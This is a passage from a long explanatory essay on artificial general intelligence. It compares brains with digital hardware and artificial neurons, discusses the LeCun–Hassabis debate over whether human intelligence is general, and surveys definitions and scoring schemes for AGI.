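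Memory causes more trouble for computers. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. A language model with 70 billion weights may have to fetch all 140 or so gigabytes of them to produce one token. Companies save energy by fetching the weights once and using them for many people's requests together, which works best if every request uses the same weights. A model that kept changing its weights during each conversation, as a brain does, would need separate changes for each user. In its account of an event it held in 2026, Workday noted that standard digital hardware forces transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to freeze their weights while they process a sequence. These limits are good evidence that hardware affects which methods work, and they may help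 explain why AI systems still lack the continual learning that Hassabis wants.

### What an artificial neuron leaves out

Artificial neurons began as a drastic simplification of brain cells. McCulloch and Pitts treated each cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. Modern artificial neurons pass on numbers instead, but they are still much simpler than real ones.

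*Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* describes how a signal passes between real neurons. An electrical pulse travels down the sending cell and releases chemicals into a narrow gap. The chemicals bind to receptors on the next cell and start a current there. Other processes can strengthen or weaken the result, some briefly and others for years.

The receiving cell is complicated too. Its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect its inputs, can do some processing before anything reaches the cell body. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) notes that much of the brain's complexity is inside individual units, while a transformer's comes from the way simple units interact across many layers.

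### Imitating one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one. The simulated cell was a pyramidal neuron, a common type with long dendrites, from a rat's cortex (the brain's outer layer). They fed the simulation random patterns of input across its whole dendritic tree and recorded when it fired, to the nearest millisecond. They then trained networks of different sizes to predict the firing from the same inputs.

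As a check, the researchers first tried a textbook model of a neuron that only adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold. One artificial neuron imitated it almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was far harder to imitate, and only a network with seven layers of 128 units each did well. Given one moment when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the correct moment about 99% of the time. The final version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of those networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

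Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. How strongly it responds depends on the voltage around it, so the effect of one input depends on recent neighbouring inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The seven layers are only an upper bound, as Beniaguev and colleagues stressed, because their training might have missed a much smaller network, so the result doesn't show that every neuron is equivalent to a thousand artificial ones. An article in Nautilus suggested that, if many neurons are deep networks in themselves, the brain's capabilities are much greater than people had thought and simulating it would take "staggeringly large" resources. But *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a much smaller design, a unit with branches and several memories that fade at different speeds.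 It matched the same kind of simulated neuron with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of this complexity the brain uses. Imitating any device exactly with parts of another kind tends to be wasteful. For example, it would take a great many neurons to multiply two ten-digit numbers as reliably as a pocket calculator. Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that only the first layer of the imitating network corresponds to connections that a real neuron can change by learning, so a neuron doesn't learn like a thousand separate units.

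A real neuron could still be more complicated than the result suggests. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the work compares one model with another, and a simulation may leave things out. Human neurons may also be more complicated than rat neurons. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for one class of human pyramidal neuron, compared with 5.5 in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that, in models of this class, about 25 parts of a human neuron's dendrites can produce strong local signals independently, compared with 14 in a rat's.

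### Does the extra detail matter?

Some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Computer scientists call this function XOR, and no single artificial neuron of the standard kind can compute it. If either input alone turns the neuron on, both together can only turn it on more strongly. But three such neurons can compute XOR, so an engineer can make up for simple units by using more of them.

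Real neurons may rarely behave in such complicated ways. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) used recordings from living mice to test how well a simple artificial neuron describes a real one. The model gives the probability that a neuron fires as σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*), where each *x* is 1 if another neuron is active and 0 if not, each *w* is a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The model has no terms for combinations of inputs. In a population of 1,485 neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, 15 well-chosen inputs accounted for half of the typical neuron's variability, and 214 accounted for over 90%. The figure was 91% in the visual cortex but only 62% in the roundworm.

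This result is less conclusive than it looks. Lynn didn't know which neurons were connected, and chose as each neuron's inputs the cells whose activity best predicted its own. If a hidden third cell drives two neurons, the activity of each will predict the other's even if neither affects the other. The hippocampal data were also divided into 30-millisecond windows, long enough to blur the fine timing that Beniaguev and colleagues captured. A neuron capable of complicated responses could look simple at this scale. But if neurons in a living animal mostly responded in complicated ways, the model would probably have fitted much worse.

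*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tests whether more complex units would make AI better. It uses networks in which the complexity of each unit and the number of units can be adjusted separately. The comparisons kept the total number of trainable values fixed, so networks with more complex units had fewer units. Units of intermediate complexity did best on two tasks, adding up spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. With four times as many trainable values, the best network for the text task had twice as many units, and each unit had 25 internal memories instead of 15.

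So the simple unit isn't obviously the best choice, and engineers may have something to learn from biology here. But these networks were small, and their success doesn't show that richer units would improve a leading language model. AI chips are extremely good at the large, regular multiplications that simple units need, so a unit that is better on paper might run slower in practice. Spieler and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding a similar optimum when they measured the computation or running time required.

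Brains also have many kinds of cell, whereas a typical transformer repeats a few kinds of component. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups, based on which genes were active. Nobody knows how many of these differences matter for thinking. Some cells supply nutrients or fight infection, and two cells can use different genes to do much the same job. To find out, researchers also have to measure what individual cells do. *The Giant Hippocampus* describes Patch-seq, which records a neuron's shape, electrical behaviour and gene activity together.

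### Do language models resemble brains?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, believes that language models and brains handle language in similar ways. In a 2025 lecture he called language models "by far the best model we have of how people understand language", according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. If he is right, hardware does not dictate how a system has to think.

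Researchers test such claims by giving people and models the same sentences. They record the people's brain activity, find the weighted combination of the model's internal numbers that best matches it, and then use that combination to predict the activity for sentences they held back. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. Because brain recordings are very noisy, they scored each model against the most variation that any model could be expected to predict. In some of the recordings, the best models reached nearly 100% of that limit. In the main set of scans, the limit was a correlation of only about 0.3 between prediction and measurement, which means predicting about a tenth of the total variation.

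Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in 2024 and found a serious problem with the earlier tests. Researchers had picked the test sentences at random, so these often came from just before or after sentences used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, which makes neighbouring recordings look alike whatever the person is reading. A trivial predictor based only on how close together two recordings were in time did better than the language models. When Feghhi and colleagues held back whole passages for testing instead, the length of a sentence, its position and fixed representations of its words explained most of what the models could predict in the main set of scans.

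A high score of this kind is weak evidence that a model thinks like a person, because two systems that both track the meanings of words will resemble each other to some extent, however they work. Models and brains may still have something in common, since a little of the match did come from context and sentence structure.

### Hinton on copying

Hinton used to think that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. He told Kantrowitz in 2026 that he had then realised digital systems have something "much better than our brains" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). The advantage is that digital systems can share what they learn by copying it.

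*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts two ways to build a machine that learns. A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so the same model gives the same results on any suitable hardware. This exactness requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. An analogue computer could save most of that energy by tolerating small irregularities in its components and learning to use them, as a brain does. But what it learned would be useless in any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. The machine could pass on its knowledge only by having another machine imitate its answers, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process".

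Digital copies of a model can share what they learn much faster than people can. Each copy studies different data and computes changes to its weights, and then all the copies adopt the average of those changes. Hinton said in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, a person would need over 3,000 years to pass on as much. A bit in a weight update is worth less than a bit in a well-chosen sentence, so the real advantage is smaller, but surely still enormous.

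The extra energy therefore brings an advantage. Developers already train models much as Hinton describes, with thousands of chips working on different parts of the data, which is a large part of how a model can learn from more text than anyone could read. Hardware also affects which learning methods work, this time in the computer's favour. Digital machines can use backpropagation, which according to Hinton scales much better than any learning method yet found for analogue machines.

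Copying doesn't make a system learn more from each example, though. A thousand copies of a model can gain a thousand years of experience in one year, but only if that experience is available to collect. Sharing also works best during training, before developers fix the weights. Hinton's contrast depends on nobody being able to read a brain in enough detail to copy what it has learned. If whole brain emulation ever succeeds, people's knowledge will be as easy to copy as a model's.

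### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are the favourite example of engineers matching nature with different hardware, since they fly without feathers or flapping wings. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a revision of his 1976 essay, used the comparison to argue that AI mostly lacked computing power. He wrote that early inventors found flight heartbreakingly difficult because their engines were too weak for their weight, but that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought computers were up to a million times too slow to see and hear as people do, and that researchers were wasting their effort on clever ways around this.

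John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which responded to a draft. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence "even with a billion times the present processing power". He also suspected that the computers of 1976 would be enough if someone knew how to program them. Moravec has been closer to the truth about the need for power. A single AI chip now does more than a billion times as many operations per second as the machine Moravec used, and AI improved enormously as chips did. But McCarthy was right that power wasn't enough, since the recent progress also needed backpropagation in deep networks and the transformer, neither of which AI researchers had in 1976.

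In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* to answer people who think the brain is too complex, mysterious or efficient for AI to match soon. He plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. He argued that engine progress determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, though the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first. He suggested that the AI equivalents of engine power are a network's size and the length of its training.

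He also explained why the brain's complexity is little evidence of how hard AI is to build. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be just as intelligent. Evolution couldn't have used that design, because such a brain would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Evolution would instead have found intricate ways to save space, and the brain would look just as it does now. Anyone who points to a feature of the brain that AI lacks therefore has to show that AI needs the feature, and that engineers won't work it out soon after they have enough computing power. Birds use far less energy than aircraft, for example, but engineers built aircraft without matching that efficiency.

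This is a strong reply to arguments that merely list differences between brains and computers. It's a much weaker reason to expect AGI by a particular date, and Kokotajlo himself called the history of flight only weak evidence. An inventor could see whether a machine flew, whereas researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence. Flight also depends on a few physical principles. George Cayley had separated the problems of lift and propulsion by 1799, a century before anyone solved both, and intelligence has no equally well-established theory. And flight is only one case. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but after some seventy years of research no fusion power station sells electricity.

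The comparison with birds and aircraft also works only because people asked aircraft to do one thing, which was to fly. No aircraft can land on a twig, live on insects, heal a broken wing or lay an egg. If AGI must do everything the brain can do, as Hassabis proposes, then the equivalent standard for aircraft would be to do everything a bird can do, and engineers have never met it. Yet aircraft carry hundreds of people across oceans, which no bird could do. Similarly, AI might change the world without meeting Hassabis's standard.

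### Is there a limit?

None of this evidence suggests that digital hardware limits how intelligent a machine can be. Even if each neuron needed a thousand artificial ones, engineers could still build an artificial brain, though it would cost more. Digital hardware would be a limit only if the brain relied on something that no digital computer can reproduce, as Penrose believes it does. The single-neuron experiment can't test that, because the neuron it imitated was already a computer program. Lynn's recordings come from real cells and give no sign of such a process, though they weren't designed to look for one.

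Physical limits may be stricter for brains than for computers. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on energy from food, and its signals are slow enough that a much larger brain would take noticeably longer to coordinate its activity. A data centre can add more chips if there is funding for them.

Power use can still limit machines in practice, especially those that move. A robot has to carry its computer and its battery, and a single 700-watt chip would use as much power as 35 human brains. The robot can send its hardest problems to a data centre, but then, unlike a person catching a falling glass, it has to stay connected and wait for the answer.

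## Is human intelligence general?

A machine that matched the brain would have general intelligence only if the brain has it, and Yann LeCun thinks the brain doesn't. In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025, he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" and said people's belief that they are general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

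Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general", because an architecture like theirs could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was struck that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

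### LeCun's count

LeCun defended his view with a calculation. He had given Lex Fridman an earlier version of it in a conversation that AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun* transcribes.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the signal it carries at any moment is a string of a million bits. A visual task such as "is there a cat?" is then a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible string. With two bits there are four strings (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can get a yes or a no, so there are 2^4 = 16 rules. With a million bits there are 2^1,000,000 strings and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules.

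A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If 32 bits are enough to record the strength of each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all. Those bits can take 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings, so the brain can represent at most that many rules, however it learns. The exponent in this number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the total number of rules has 301,030. A brain could therefore perform almost none of the possible visual tasks, and LeCun concludes that people are extremely specialised.

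The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical device. A computer with *N* bits of memory has at most 2^*N* settings, so it would need 2^1,000,000 bits of memory to be capable of every rule on a million bits. There are about 10⁸⁷ possible black-and-white pictures measuring just 17 pixels by 17, so a machine that could learn any rule for sorting them would need about 10⁸⁷ bits, or ten million for every atom in the observable universe. Nothing made of matter is general in this sense, so the arithmetic doesn't show that people are any more specialised than other things.

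No one would want most of these rules either, because nearly all of them have no pattern and can only be described by listing the answer for each picture. LeCun made a similar point about gases when talking to Fridman. People can know a gas's volume, pressure and temperature, and they treat the rest, such as the motion of each molecule, as heat. They ended up describing people as "general to all the things we can imagine". That grants people much more generality than LeCun's verdict does, and it may be all that Hassabis's argument needs.

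LeCun's other example does concern people in particular. Suppose a device in front of your eyes moved each pixel to a randomly chosen new place, which stayed the same from then on. No information would be lost, and a computer with a list of where each pixel went, which would take up about 2.3 megabytes, could restore the picture at once. But LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the visual cortex could cope, because its cells mostly connect to cells that deal with nearby points, and the device would send nearby points to distant parts of the cortex. People do get used to goggles that turn the world upside down, but those keep neighbouring points together. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer would learn from scrambled pictures as easily as from normal ones.

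Nobody has tried this on a growing child, but the anatomy makes LeCun's prediction plausible. However, the prediction is only about vision, which is one part of human intelligence. A person who saw only noise through the device might still work out what it was doing and build a second one to reverse it.

### General in Turing's sense

Hassabis called brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that Turing described in 1936. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any computer program by hand. But a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had enough memory and time, and nobody thought it was generally intelligent. The ability to run any program is therefore far too easy a standard for general intelligence, while LeCun's count sets a standard that nothing can meet.

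Carrying out a program is also different from learning one, and Hassabis claimed that a general system could *learn* anything computable. Taken literally, this is false of any learner that is itself computable. Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Someone who knows how it works can write a program that runs the learner to get its next prediction, then prints the other digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however long it studies. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a similar argument in 1963. If the brain is computable, as Hassabis believes, there are computable sequences that it can never learn either. Hardly anyone will meet such a sequence in daily life, but their existence means that people can't be general in the sense of being able to learn anything computable.

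### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave universal intelligence, the other term in Hassabis's reply, its standard definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from the informal idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

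- *π* is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
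- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the program halves it.
- Υ(*π*), the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, and nobody thinks 58 is the more intelligent answer.

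Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent presses "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever it switches buttons. The second is chess. If their shortest programs took 3 and 10 bits (real ones would be far longer), their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. The rewards below are also invented.

| Agent | Reward in the button game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
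| Deep Blue | 0 | 1 | 0/8 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 |
| A simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.113 |

The learner is very bad at chess but scores about 115 times as high as Deep Blue. This fits Legg and Hutter's view that flexibility separates people from machines like Deep Blue. They pointed out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

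People would presumably score far above Deep Blue, but nobody can calculate by how much, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with chess built in, chess might take 3 bits and the button game 10, so Deep Blue would beat the learner. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language, but this helps only if people can agree on which languages are reasonable.

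AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and chooses the action with the best expected result, gets the highest possible score. It avoids Putnam's trap only because it isn't computable, which also means nobody can build it. So Hassabis is right to separate general from universal intelligence, at least if "universal" means perfect. But Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale, not a threshold, and it's a better guide to generality than LeCun's count. It gives most of its weight to environments with patterns an agent could find, whereas LeCun's count gives every rule equal weight, even those with no pattern.

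### No free lunch

Hassabis cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which LeCun's side also relies on, when he conceded that finite systems have to specialise. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert also proved a version for learning.

For example, suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster sees three days and predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four days. For each of the eight ways the first three days can go, the fourth is sunny in one sequence and rainy in another. Any rule for predicting the fourth day is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, whether it predicts the same weather as the day before or the opposite.

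But this treats all 16 sequences as equally likely, and real weather comes in spells, so "same as yesterday" is the better rule. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warned against reading the theorems as support for assuming that all problems are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all methods to tie when the problems in a set are equally likely. For each problem it contains, the set must also contain every version that shuffles which option has which value. The set of smooth hillsides does not meet this condition, because shuffling the heights turns a hillside into a jumble of spikes. A climber who always walks uphill will therefore beat one who wanders at random. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people care about are unlikely to meet the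 condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how unusual real problems are. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, yet real data can usually be compressed a great deal. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had no visual structure, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. One learner can evidently be good at many real problems because those problems share some structure. The learner needs a built-in preference for that kind of structure, as Hassabis said, and so does a brain.

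### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue at length that human intelligence isn't general. They use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They argue that he clearly isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and that he seems good only because humans are bad at chess and he is much less bad than the rest.

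This shows that people don't reach the highest level at everything they learn, but generality is the range of things a system can learn. Carlsen, like Kasparov, can do many things besides play chess, unlike the programs that beat him. "Objectively bad" is also an odd description, since both Carlsen and the computer would win every game against an opponent who moved at random.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, which is that calling human intelligence general is circular. People who call it general usually mean either that an educated adult can do a wide range of things or that humans as a group can specialise in any task. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the perfect example of it. The objection is fair against anyone who defines "general" as "able to do whatever humans can do", but not against someone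 who gives the word an independent meaning, such as the ability to learn tasks very unlike those that shaped the learner.

They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. Their claim about human limits is true, but it repeats LeCun's counting argument and applies equally to any AI they might prefer.

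Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem to dismiss definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. Such definitions do require the impossible, but they could exclude patternless tasks and lose nothing of interest. A more practical argument is that a system with a fixed budget will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, so the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. This is plausible, but it is a separate claim from the theorem, and it leaves open how much better the specialist would be. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* argues that the margin might be tiny, and that engineers could increase the budget and combine all the specialists into one large system. Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a broad system could match a specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. The brain also has specialised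 parts, and it's hard to see why a system made of them can't be general.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. The emphasis on learning is sensible, because no list of tasks will ever be complete, and ARC-AGI-3 already tests something similar. But SAI still uses humans as a standard, and sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The paper also leaves "useful" undefined. Without a list of useful tasks, nobody can say when a system has achieved SAI, which is close to the paper's own criticism of AGI.

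### Mathematics and aircraft

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 is the best reply, and Sutskever's point about programming supports it. Writing is about 5,000 years old, calculus about 350 and powered flight little more than 120, too recent for natural selection to have done much to prepare people for them. People may learn such skills by reusing older abilities. But if any skill that people manage to learn counts as within the evolved range, no skill could be evidence that people are general, and Goldfeder and colleagues' claim is as circular as the one they attack.

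Flying is a particularly good case because some inherited traits make people worse at it. In cloud, the inner ear can't distinguish a long, steady turn from level flight, and a pilot who trusts it can lose control within minutes. Pilots overcome this through training, which teaches them to ignore their sense of balance and rely on their instruments.

The training and the dials came from other people, however. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus with the help of algebra, printed books and numerals that originated in India, and nobody raised alone would have got that far. Even exact arithmetic seems to depend on culture. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers above about five. The speakers compared large groups of dots nearly as well as French speakers did, but failed at exact subtraction with numbers beyond the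 range of their number words.

LeCun could take people's reliance on culture as evidence that the unaided brain is rather narrow. Hassabis could answer that making and using culture is what a general intelligence does. Other animals don't gain the same range of abilities from the same surroundings. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned to use some signs, but none has learned algebra. So culture supplies much of the human range, but only to a brain that can take it in, which favours Hassabis's view.

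Counting tools as part of human intelligence requires more care. A pencil helps a mathematician think, but a chess program chooses the moves itself, and someone who copies them hasn't become better at chess. If every tool counted, human intelligence would include whatever people's machines could do, and no AI could be more general than a person who owned it.

### Which kinds of generality do people have?

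With teaching and tools, people can learn a very wide and still growing range of skills that evolution didn't prepare them for, though no one person learns more than a small part of that range in a lifetime. People can't learn every possible rule or every computable sequence, and neither can any machine anyone could build. They also don't reach the highest level at everything they learn, and their senses probably can't get used to some simple patterns, such as scrambled pictures.

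The breadth of human intelligence is enough for the existence proof, because AGI has to handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, not every conceivable one. But the proof concerns brains that grew up among other people, and no brain is known to have learned mathematics or engineering without them. The proof also gives no reason to treat the human range as the only one possible. A machine might have an equally wide range that only partly overlapped with ours, and there would be no obvious way to decide which was more general.

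## Which humans and which abilities do definitions of AGI use?

People differ so much that "as intelligent as a human" could describe many different machines. Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people has to decide which people to use, which of their abilities count, and how well a machine has to do. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that AI companies leave much of this open. Google, for instance, has defined AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Humans" here could mean the best people at each task, an average of everyone, or someone picked at random.

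### The main definitions

Hassabis sets the highest standard. He requires AGI to have every cognitive ability of the human mind, up to the level of Einstein and Mozart.

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles the employment test that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, one of many tests listed in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Nilsson wanted machines to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Under the charter's definition, systems must outperform humans rather than just do acceptable work, but only at most economically valuable work. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure work by jobs, hours or wages,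 or whether physical work counts.

Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative, a term he prefers to AGI, once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. "Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. This standard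 is much harder to meet than a comparison with all adults, because the median adult can't speak Finnish or read an X-ray at all.

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because with enough training data developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. His definition uses people mainly to show how little practice a new task should take.

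*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to compare it with a large sample of adults who finished secondary school.

| Definition | Which people? | Which abilities? | How well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The most gifted people in history | Everything the human mind can do | As well as the best |
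| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Most economically valuable work | Better than people |
| Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks | 50th percentile for "Competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Full marks in all ten |
| Chollet | Ordinary people | Learning new skills | With as little experience as people need |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | A percentile for each, with no official pass mark |

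LeCun and his co-authors' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would combine Chollet's emphasis on learning with a level above the human one.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Researchers developed it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spotting a rule in a series, at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper.

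One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
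| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
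| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. The ten points for reasoning, for example, are two for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the four induction points and the adaptation point. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

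The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions but doesn't supply a fixed exam. Anyone can test a system with the best material available and score it themselves. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, though two graders may give the same model different scores.

The "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is an unusual person. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. One sample question asks for the value of *k* that makes the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equal 1 (the answer is 4). Many adults with good degrees in history or law couldn't answer it, so they would fall short of general intelligence by this standard.

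The total can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would still gain nine points from its speed, though it's doubtful that something unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages that can penalise uneven scores. It raises each domain's score, written as a fraction, to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. The lower *p* is, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = ½ it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, GPT-5's score does too, because it has a zero in one domain.

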